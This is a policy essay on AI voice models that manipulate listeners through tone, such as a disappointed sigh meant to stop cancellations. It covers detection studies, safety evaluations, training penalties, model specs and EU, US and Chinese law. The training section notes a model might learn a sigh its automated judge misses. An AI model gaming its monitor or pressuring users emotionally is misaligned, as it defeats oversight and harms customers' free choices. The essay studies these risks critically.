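Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue*, had synthetic voices read film dialogues that earlier annotators had labelled as manipulative or non-manipulative. Qwen2.5-Omni, an open-source audio model, correctly identified 87 of 250 manipulative clips (34.8%) and 74 of 90 non-manipulative clips (82.2%).

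Those error rates would make the detector almost useless for monitoring calls. If 100 of every 10,000 calls were manipulative, it would flag about 35 of them and 1,760 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. It classified nearly half of the manipulative clips it caught as intimidation, perhaps because a threatening voice is easy to hear. The researchers also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro and another model, but both flagged too many harmless clips, often because a speaker sounded agitated.

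People found the task hard too. Volunteers judged 100 of the dialogues, and their majority verdict matched the original label 72% of the time when they read the text and 56% when they listened. Half of the dialogues had been labelled manipulative, so guessing would match the label about 50% of the time. With 100 dialogues, the 56% for audio could be due to chance.

This doesn't mean that manipulative speech escapes notice. The original labels described the words, and the synthetic voices read each line separately, without the timing of a real argument, so some of the manipulation may have been lost. Chen and colleagues note that they measured how easy manipulation is to detect, not how it affects listeners. To test detectors of manipulative delivery, researchers would need clips that share the same words and are labeled by how they sound.

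### What benchmarks and system cards test

Most existing benchmarks cover only half of the problem. Manipulation benchmarks focus on what models say. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that DarkBench, one of the best known, found manipulative patterns in about half of conversations across 14 models. Akbulut and colleagues list others that test for deception or whether a model refuses unethical persuasion, but none of these examines tone of voice.

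Speech benchmarks examine a model's vocal delivery, but for quality. *WavBench* (2026) describes how such tests have progressed from the content of spoken replies to emotion, accent and prosody. On a test of expressiveness, a model that can sound convincingly heartbroken should score higher than one that can't, whether or not it uses the skill to stop people cancelling a subscription. There appears to be no established benchmark for whether a model changes its delivery to manipulate people.

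Developers' system cards for new models have the same gap. The closest precedent is still OpenAI's 2024 persuasion trial of GPT-4o's voice, which did not isolate the effect of tone. Elsewhere in that evaluation, OpenAI scored only the text of the model's replies unless the audio needed direct checking, as when it tested whether the model had switched to an unapproved voice. The company acknowledged that scoring only the text could miss background noises and sound effects.

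OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) includes new safety tests based on how people use voice models. In the tests for emotional reliance on the model, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on difficult examples from real users, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor, a difference that could be due to chance. On synthetic examples, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91 and its predecessor scored 0.72. Internal and external testers also tried to provoke "scams and manipulation", but the card gives no separate results for those attempts. It reports no test of whether the model's tone influences people or changes when the model is selling something. Persuasion was one of the four risks OpenAI rated for GPT-4o, but it isn't one of the three rated for GPT-Live.

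In its model cards, Google DeepMind infers the safety of its voice models from tests of other models. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) reasons that the voice model is less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached none of the company's thresholds for severe risk. *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) makes a similar argument. Neither card reports a manipulation test on audio output.

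That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, where a less capable model is probably less dangerous. It is weaker for sound, because a text-to-speech system that can't reason may still convey disappointment by voice, which the most capable text-only model can't do. Google DeepMind's thresholds concern severe harm, though, and keeping a subscription a month longer than intended falls well short of that.

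Developers test for manipulation in general. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on it, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes harmful manipulation among the types of misuse it covers. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, state that they tested only text and left audio for later. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) announced that Google DeepMind would study audio, video and images next.

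### Ethics

Researchers testing manipulative sound have to mislead participants, because people who know the purpose of the trial may discount the feeling being studied. If the disappointed voice raises the share who stay from 50% to 53%, about 130 people in a group of 4,360 will make a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made. Researchers should therefore use small decisions that people can reverse.

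The text trials offer some precedents. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary decisions, excluded people who reported physical or mental health conditions, and explained the good options afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues used invented investment funds and supplements, but let people give up part of a bonus payment, so the choice seemed to cost them money. Participants then watched a video explaining the deception and took a compulsory quiz on it. A voice trial could add a second check on people's moods, since learning that guilt was induced deliberately doesn't always make it go away.

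These precautions also limit what a trial can find. People with depression or anxiety may be unusually sensitive to a disappointed voice, and a trial that excludes them can't measure this. It would be hard to justify including them just to see how much harm a sales tactic does. It is safer to test whether a model changes its tone when a recorded customer sounds vulnerable, without exposing any participants to the result.

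*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a Zurich team that sought realism at the expense of consent, secretly using GPT-4o to argue with people on Reddit. The team's accounts used invented identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. They were more persuasive than about 98% of users, whereas GPT-4o had reached roughly the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test of similar arguments. Linch calls the study unethical but more realistic, because real manipulators lie too.

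The comparison is loose because OpenAI had paid raters judge the arguments, while the Zurich team counted changes of mind. Secrecy is also less useful in a voice trial, since people can agree to join a study of phone services and to learn some details only afterwards, and still hear the voice as an ordinary customer would.

### Whether short tests predict long use

Testing a voice in a single call may overestimate its effect. People may feel guilty the first time an assistant sounds hurt but dismiss it by the tenth. King warns that behaviour in Google DeepMind's experiments doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside them, and the persuasive effects of voice that OpenAI measured had almost disappeared after a week. However, a short-lived effect can still influence a customer who decides during the call.

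Testing with a single call may also underestimate the effect. Someone who has talked to a voice every evening for a year may care more about disappointing it than someone hearing it for the first time. When Sabour and colleagues gave participants emotional problems, they became somewhat more likely to switch to a harmful option as the session went on, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Some effects of AI conversation also last. Linch cites an experiment in which talking to GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. But those conversations relied on words, and a mood is likely to fade sooner than a changed belief.

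To test whether the effect of a disappointed voice changes with familiarity, researchers could give people an assistant for several months. Each time a person faced a small decision, such as whether to renew a feature, the assistant would use a level or disappointed voice, chosen at random. Researchers could then calculate Δ separately for each month. If it fell towards zero, people would be getting used to the voice, and if it rose, familiarity would be making them easier to influence. Detecting a three-point effect in any one month would take about 8,720 decisions that month, and detecting a change in the effect would take more. A large voice service could collect that many quickly, but its users would have to agree to months of occasional manipulation.

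## Limits set by developers and by law

If a company learns from a trial that a disappointed voice keeps 30 more customers in every 1,000, it can stop using that voice, but it is less clear that anyone could force it to. Most published rules on manipulation concern words, hidden messages or serious harm, and a disappointed tone may involve none of these.

### What a developer can change

Developers can train a model on its delivery as well as its words. Raters have to listen to the replies, because transcripts don't capture sounds such as sighs. The cleanest training examples are pairs of recordings in which one voice reads the same sentence twice, once in a level tone and once sounding hurt. Because the words are identical, the model can only learn a preference about sound if training rewards the level reading whenever a customer is making a decision.

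That preference has to compete with any commercial goal. In the earlier example, 330 of 1,000 callers stayed after a sigh and 300 after a level voice, so a model that earns one point for each caller who stays gains 0.03 points per call by sighing. Suppose that an automated judge deducts λ points whenever it detects pressure, and that it flags a share q of the sighs and, by mistake, a share f of the level replies. Training favours the level voice only if

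λ(q − f) > 0.03.

The open-source model that Chen and colleagues tested on film dialogue flagged 34.8% of manipulative clips and 17.8% of harmless ones. With a judge that poor, λ would have to be about 0.18 points, more than half of what an average call earns. The model being trained might also learn a kind of sigh that the judge misses. It is safer to reward that model for handling the request correctly than for keeping the customer.

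A cap on expressive range limits how far the voice can move from its usual pitch, pace and loudness. It has to work in both directions. Sad speech is low, slow, quiet and even, so a cap meant to prevent shouting or sobbing would miss disappointment. The cap also has to cover several features together, because listeners roughly add them up. If each of five features may move by up to 1.5 standard deviations, a voice that moves all five by 1 stays within every limit, but its combined departure is √5, or about 2.2. A cap on the combined figure would rule out that voice, but also many harmless jokes.

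Another option is to require neutral delivery only when a customer buys, cancels or gives consent. Speech always has some tone, so "neutral" needs a definition. It could mean that the voice sounds the same whether the customer says yes or no, which a company could test. Testers could filter out the high frequencies that make words intelligible, play the remaining melody to listeners, and ask them to guess which choice the customer had made. If the guesses are no better than chance, the voice probably sounds the same for both choices.

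A switch to neutral delivery can still come too late. Juslin and Västfjäll estimate that a feeling aroused by music usually lasts at least five minutes, so a customer may still have it during the neutral part of the call. A voice that has been warm for ten minutes and turns flat when the customer asks to cancel may also sound offended. The developer would have to make the voice less warm well before the decision, or keep it moderately warm throughout.

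If users can control the voice and music, developers don't have to choose one tone for everyone. A setting could turn off background music or limit emotional expression, and the product should remember the user's choice. But few people will look for a setting that counteracts an influence they haven't noticed, so the default matters more than the available options. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), a position paper by a network of digital rights groups, proposes that features designed to increase spending or time should be off until a user chooses them. Applied to voices, this would mean that a product uses a plain voice unless the user chooses an emotional one.

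Software can also check audio as the model produces it. For GPT-4o, OpenAI built a classifier that blocked the output if the voice departed from the approved one. In the company's tests, it caught every meaningful departure, and about 4% of its alarms in English were false. Checking for emotional pressure is harder because there is no approved recording to compare with, and generating a neutral reading of the same words for comparison takes time in a live conversation. Checking a random sample of calls afterwards would be cheaper and would still show managers what their product is doing.

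The remaining measure is to keep emotion sensing separate from commercial goals. A company could let its voice assistant detect that a caller is upset, and slow down or offer a human agent, without letting the part of the system that chooses offers use that information. This is simple when separate programs handle sensing and selling. But a speech-to-speech model takes in the caller's tone directly, so deleting an emotion label accomplishes little. The company would have to let a text model that receives only a transcript choose the offers, and avoid training the voice model on sales.

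### Costs for accessibility, art and care

Limits on how synthetic voices sound can hurt people who depend on those voices. Someone who has lost the ability to speak through motor neurone disease may talk through a synthetic voice, and has as much reason as anyone else to plead, sulk or sigh. A cap on emotional expression designed for sales calls would restrict that person's speech. If a company instead moved every cancellation to a silent button, it would have to make sure blind customers could use the button.

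Drama needs unpleasant emotions too. Audiobook narrators need to sound threatening in thrillers, and singers need to sound heartbroken in some songs. Blunt filters have already blocked some harmless uses. To protect copyright, OpenAI instructed GPT-4o early on not to sing, which also stopped it from singing lullabies.

In health care, the goal may be to change how someone feels without reasoning with them. A soothing voice can help a frightened patient through a scan. The same voice is more troubling just before a request for consent to surgery, because it may lead the patient to ask fewer questions.

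These cases suggest basing limits on the situation in which a sound is used rather than on the sound itself. A developer can allow a voice its full range of expression in a story, but require it to treat the listener's options evenly when the company stands to gain from the choice. This is hardest to apply when a product does both, such as a companion app that comforts people and sells them a more expensive plan in the same conversation.

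### What companies' own rules cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and includes some rules specifically about voice. It ranks instructions by authority. Root rules override all the others. They are followed by OpenAI's system rules, developers' instructions, users' requests and, last, guidelines, which context alone can override.

In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a system rule restricts the model to the preset voice that the user or developer selected. The model may vary its tone and pace as much as a person could, which leaves room for a sigh. Under a guideline, spoken replies should be "contextually emotive", as if a person were speaking. OpenAI does regulate some sounds for their effect, since its rule on erotic and gory content covers noises as well as words.

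The rules on manipulation are broader, but they don't clearly cover manipulation ordered by a business customer. The model must never use psychological manipulation to steer users towards an agenda "of its own", and it may not pursue sales for OpenAI or other makers of language models. If a subscription company tells the model to keep its customers, however, the agenda is the company's. OpenAI also promises not to let its models be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and its usage policies bind developers. A company that ordered a guilt-inducing voice might therefore break the rules, but the document doesn't settle the case.

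In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells the model to use empathetic language when it refuses a refund, and to keep that instruction secret. In the approved answer, the model explains that it can't authorise refunds and doesn't mention the instruction about empathy. The example concerns wording, and empathy is usually welcome in that situation. But a company could hide an instruction to sound hurt in the same way, and the customer would have no reason to ask about it.

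OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August 2026 update to the document. The main changes concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what models can do. The notes mention no change to the rules on voice, though they refer to a few small edits.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a standard that suits emotional sound better. It permits Claude to appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it treats discomfort about disclosing an influence as a warning sign. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, lists non-manipulation among the document's components of honesty, along with being truthful and transparent. A voice that sounds hurt when nobody is hurt would plausibly fail the accuracy test. However, a standard for a language model doesn't necessarily control how its replies sound. If another company's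 text-to-speech system reads Claude's honest sentence in a wounded tone, the listener may still feel guilty even though Claude followed the standard.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses manipulation only when the harm is severe. Voice companies' policies tend to focus on fraud and on whose voice a customer copies. ElevenLabs, for example, prohibits copying a person's voice without permission. Such rules protect the person whose voice is copied, but do little to protect a listener from manipulation by a licensed voice, such as one made to sound disappointed.

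### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct legal rule. According to Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), its prohibitions have applied since February 2, 2025. The most serious fines are 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company breaks the ban on manipulation only if the facts meet every element:

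| Element | Does the cancellation sigh meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system | Yes |
| The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | It isn't subliminal, but it is arguably manipulative |
| The technique is meant to distort behaviour materially, or does so, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Uncertain |
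| Someone therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made | Yes, for about 30 customers in 1,000 in the invented trial |
| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Probably not, if the cost is a few months' fees |

The Commission's guidelines explain these terms. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) announced them two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines aren't binding, and courts can read the Act differently. The law firm Wiggin quotes their description of subliminal techniques, which include auditory messages that influence behaviour without being consciously registered, such as speech at low volume or under other sounds. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) also lists "subaudible" cues, which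 people can't detect at all. The evidence that such sounds work is weak, so this part of the ban matters less in practice than it might seem.

A more relevant example in the guidelines is background audio that alters people's moods, for instance by making them anxious. The guidelines treat it as a possible manipulative technique if it influences behaviour to the point of significant harm, so sound is not exempt simply because people can hear it. The sad piano under the cancellation notice would fit this example except for the harm.

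The guidelines recognise that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from the way training rewards it, so the word "purposefully" does not necessarily exclude a model that learned to sigh without anyone asking. They are more lenient if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took appropriate precautions. A company that rewarded a model for retaining users, never listened to its calls and kept using it would have a weak defence.

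Material distortion is harder to judge. A customer who feels guilty still knows the price and can cancel, so the company could argue that the sigh didn't appreciably impair an informed choice. A regulator could reply that guilt about disappointing a machine isn't information about the membership. The Act doesn't ban persuasion, and its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, accept common and legitimate advertising. They also exempt lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, if the patient explicitly consents.

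Most uses of the sigh would escape the ban because they wouldn't cause significant harm. The recitals refer to important effects on health or finances. If a hurt-sounding voice persuaded a man in debt to take out a ruinous loan, the financial harm could easily be significant. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it also requires significant harm.

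The Act left older media rules in place. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that European law already prohibited subliminal techniques in media advertising. Under that ban, a hidden message in a television advertisement is illegal even if it causes no harm.

### Emotion recognition and disclosure

The AI Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* describes this as a ban on employers tracking their staff's emotions. Under the EU guidelines, a call centre may not track its employees' anger through their voices, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers' anger this way.

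The difference exists because workers can't easily refuse to be monitored, but it leaves callers with less protection than the employees who take their calls. The Act classes emotion recognition outside the banned settings as high-risk, which brings duties such as managing risks, keeping records and arranging human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

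The definition of emotion recognition also depends on purpose, and covers systems meant to infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include a voice. A system that labels each caller "angry" or "calm" clearly qualifies. A speech-to-speech model may respond to anger without producing such a label, and its maker could argue that inferring emotions is not its purpose. That argument is weaker if the maker advertises the model's ability to respond to users' emotions. Software that works only from transcripts, as PAIR did, appears to fall outside the definition, even if it estimates feelings fairly well.

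The original timetable also applied the Act's disclosure rules from August 2, 2026. They address four situations:

- When people talk to an AI system, its provider must make sure that they know, unless it is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate audio must mark the output so that software can recognise it as synthetic.
- Companies that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it.
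- Companies that use deepfakes must disclose them, though the duty is lighter for clearly artistic or fictional works.

Customers can't learn from any of these disclosures why a voice sounds as it does. A caller who hears "You are speaking to an AI system that analyses your voice" may reasonably assume that the analysis improves the service. A more useful notice would be "This voice may sound sad when you ask to cancel, because that keeps more customers." Companies are unlikely to give such a notice voluntarily, which is a good reason to require it. It might not remove the voice's effect on callers, but companies would probably drop practices they had to disclose this plainly.

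Notices also have drawbacks. In the 2019 sales experiment, far fewer people bought anything once the chatbot had identified itself, and people who heard a long warning before every call would learn to ignore warnings. It makes more sense to put the notice about tone just before a decision, and to put the machine-readable mark in the audio, where auditors can find it without disturbing the caller.

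### Rules outside the EU

Other jurisdictions regulate parts of the same problem, but few of their rules would apply to the cancellation sigh:

| Rule | What it restricts | Would it apply to a sigh on a company's own phone line? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Broadcasting Code | Influencing audiences without their full awareness | No, because it covers broadcasters |
| US rules on automated calls | Calling people with an artificial voice without consent | No, because the customer made the call |
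| New York and California laws on companion chatbots | Companion services that hide that they are AI or neglect suicidal users | No, because both exempt customer service |
| China's 2025 draft on humanlike AI | Emotional manipulation and "emotional traps", among other things | Possibly, if the service counts as emotional interaction |
| IEEE 7014 | Nothing by law, since it is a voluntary standard | Only if the company adopts it |

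The British rule has the broadest wording. It prohibits broadcasters from using techniques that influence the minds of viewers or listeners who aren't "fully aware" of what has happened. It applies even if no one is harmed or buys anything. Taken literally, it could cover most film music, because few viewers are fully aware of how the music affects them. Broadcasters use film music every day, so the rule evidently depends on a narrower reading of "technique".

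American rules focus on consent and identity. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so companies generally need a person's prior consent before calling with one. The Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that trial courts don't have to follow the commission's reading of that law, so there is some room for dispute. Once a person has consented, the commission's ruling doesn't limit how persuasive or sorrowful the voice may sound.

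New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to remind users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours, that they aren't talking to a human. California's law followed in January 2026 and lets injured users sue. It exempts a smart speaker only if the device neither sustains a relationship across conversations nor produces output likely to elicit emotional responses. It is one of the few laws whose coverage of a voice product depends on the product's emotional effect, but the duties it imposes concern disclosure and safety, not tone.

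In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft measures for services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally through text, images, audio or video. The draft would prohibit using emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions and require companion services to let users leave easily. These provisions seem aimed at cases such as a voice that begs a lonely user not to hang up. They could change before taking effect, so the draft is better evidence of the regulator's concerns than of companies' final obligations.

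The engineering association IEEE published its standard 7014 in 2024. It sets out ethical practices for designing and using systems with "emulated empathy", meaning systems that detect, respond to or simulate feelings. A company could use it to decide who must approve an emotional voice and what records to keep. But the standard is voluntary, and a business that profits from making people feel guilty has little reason to adopt it.

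### Consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

European consumer law may be a better fit for the sigh than the AI Act. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, in force since 2005, prohibits practices that cause the average consumer to make a purchase or similar decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. It applies to human and synthetic voices alike and doesn't require significant harm. Its blacklist covers one appeal to guilt, barring a seller from explicitly telling consumers that the seller's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. That entry wouldn't cover a voice that hints at the same thing without words, so a regulator would have to rely on the general rules against unfairness and undue pressure.

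On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation. The proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), explains that the old framework predates personalisation and subscription-based digital services. The regulation is not yet law because Parliament and the EU's member governments still have to agree on it. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some widespread violations.

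The most relevant provision, Article 10, prohibits online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Similar wording in the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms, but Article 10 would cover any trader with an online interface. A voice assistant inside a shopping app would probably count as an online interface. An ordinary phone line might not, even if the same model answers it. The general ban on unfair practices would still apply to the phone line.

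The proposal also includes a blacklist of deceptive designs that are always unfair. Two days earlier, Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) had reported that a draft listed ten. The Commission could add others without new legislation. In principle, these could include "changing the tone of a synthetic voice to discourage cancellation", and regulators would then not have to prove an effect in each case. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an off switch for addictive features and new rules on subscriptions, so the proposal may make cancelling easier whatever the voice sounds like.

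According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option the Commission preferred in its impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the corresponding article of the proposal covers only minors and sensitive categories of data. The article might therefore not cover a system that detects when an adult is tired or lonely and changes its music accordingly. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) also leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when they deal with AI agents.

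In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at EDRi, welcomes the new prohibitions but argues that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. She cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent 13.7 billion euros of consumer losses a year, including wasted time. Leaving the work to users would be especially unfair with emotional voices, because users would have to notice a tone, guess its purpose and find the setting that turns it off while trying to cancel.

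### Whether a harm threshold can catch small effects

Suppose each customer who stays because of the disappointed voice pays 10 euros a month for three extra months. Each loses 30 euros, which is hardly significant harm. But if a million people call to cancel each year and the voice keeps an extra 3% of them, 30,000 customers lose 900,000 euros in total.

A harm threshold can catch this only if regulators add up the losses. They could do so in three ways:

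| What regulators add up | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One person's losses over time | A companion app that sells a little more every week for years | The person may never notice a pattern |
| Many people's losses to one company | The 900,000 euros above | No single customer suffers significant harm |
| One person's losses to many companies | Twenty subscriptions, each with its own reluctant voice | No single company causes significant harm |

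The AI Act offers some support for adding up small harms. It refers to harm to a "group of persons", and its recitals mention harms that accumulate over time. A regulator could argue that 900,000 euros is significant harm to the group. A company would reply that a group can't suffer significantly if no member does. The wording permits either reading. American consumer law is clearer. In a 1980 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission accepted that a small harm to a large number of people can count as substantial injury. Neither approach covers the customer with twenty subscriptions.

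It is also hard to prove that the voice changed a particular customer's decision. In the invented trial, 330 of 1,000 customers stayed after hearing the sigh, and 300 would have stayed anyway. If the voice drove nobody away, it changed the decision of 30 of the 330, or about 9%. For any one of them, the voice very probably made no difference. Every individual lawsuit could therefore fail for lack of proof, even though the company is influencing customers. Only an experiment on many people can show the effect, and the company is most likely to have run one.

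Access to companies' own tests therefore matters at least as much as the size of the threshold. The *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends that businesses be made to prove they comply when consumers point to possible misconduct, and that consumers be protected from unfair practices "regardless of the harm they may cause". Under such rules, a company that had tested a level voice against a disappointed one would have to produce the results.

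In a policy brief published six months before the proposal, DSA Observatory (2026) goes further, arguing that rules aimed at individual decisions aren't enough on their own to deal with designs that gradually shape people's behaviour and goals. A voice that someone hears every night for a year could work like that. EDRi would presume addictive design that uses emotional profiling to be unfair unless the company could justify it. The long-term effects of emotional voices are still largely unknown, so these proposals rest more on caution than on measurements.

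### The case against broader bans

The best argument against a broader ban is that the evidence is weak. In the larger experiments, when tone had any effect, it was usually modest, and no published trial shows that a synthetic sigh keeps people subscribed. A legislature that bans emotional voices now might burden thousands of useful products to prevent a harm that turns out to be trivial. If it waits, companies can keep experimenting on customers in private, but legislators can write a better rule once regulators have seen the results.

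A ban on influencing people emotionally would also be too vague. Any tone of voice may affect someone, so developers could not tell which voices were legal. Cautious companies would choose flat voices, which would be worse for people who benefit from warmth. Less scrupulous companies would risk breaking the law, and a regulator with few staff would mostly catch the companies that keep good records.

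Industry groups add that the law already covers much of this. Peters (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, for the Computer and Communications Industry Association, objects that the proposal duplicates other legislation despite the Commission's promise to reduce bureaucracy. The complaint has some force, because an emotional voice in a shopping app could fall under the AI Act, consumer law and data protection law at once. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection, has defended the Commission's wider programme, saying that simplification doesn't mean lowering standards, as Duball (2026) reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*. The three laws also address different problems: serious harm from AI, unfair commercial pressure and misuse of personal data. The cancellation sigh could be too mild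 to breach the AI Act but still break consumer law.

A ban aimed only at AI would forbid a machine from sighing in disappointment when a customer tries to cancel, but would let a human agent do the same. Some companies have trained human agents to keep customers on the line. One reason to be stricter with machines is that a company can test 50 voices on a million callers and use the most effective one in every call, which no sales team could do. But a customer who feels too guilty to cancel loses the same amount of money either way.

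A narrow rule would answer most of these objections. Legislators could require sellers to use the same tone whether a customer says yes or no to a purchase, a cancellation or a request for consent. The rule would cover both human and synthetic voices, and large companies would have to keep the results of any tests of tone. Storytellers, carers and people who speak through a device could still use any tone they liked. The rule would be difficult to enforce against human agents, because nobody can make a tired employee keep a fixed intonation. An inspector could test a synthetic voice by calling a few hundred times, cancelling in half of the calls and measuring the difference in tone.
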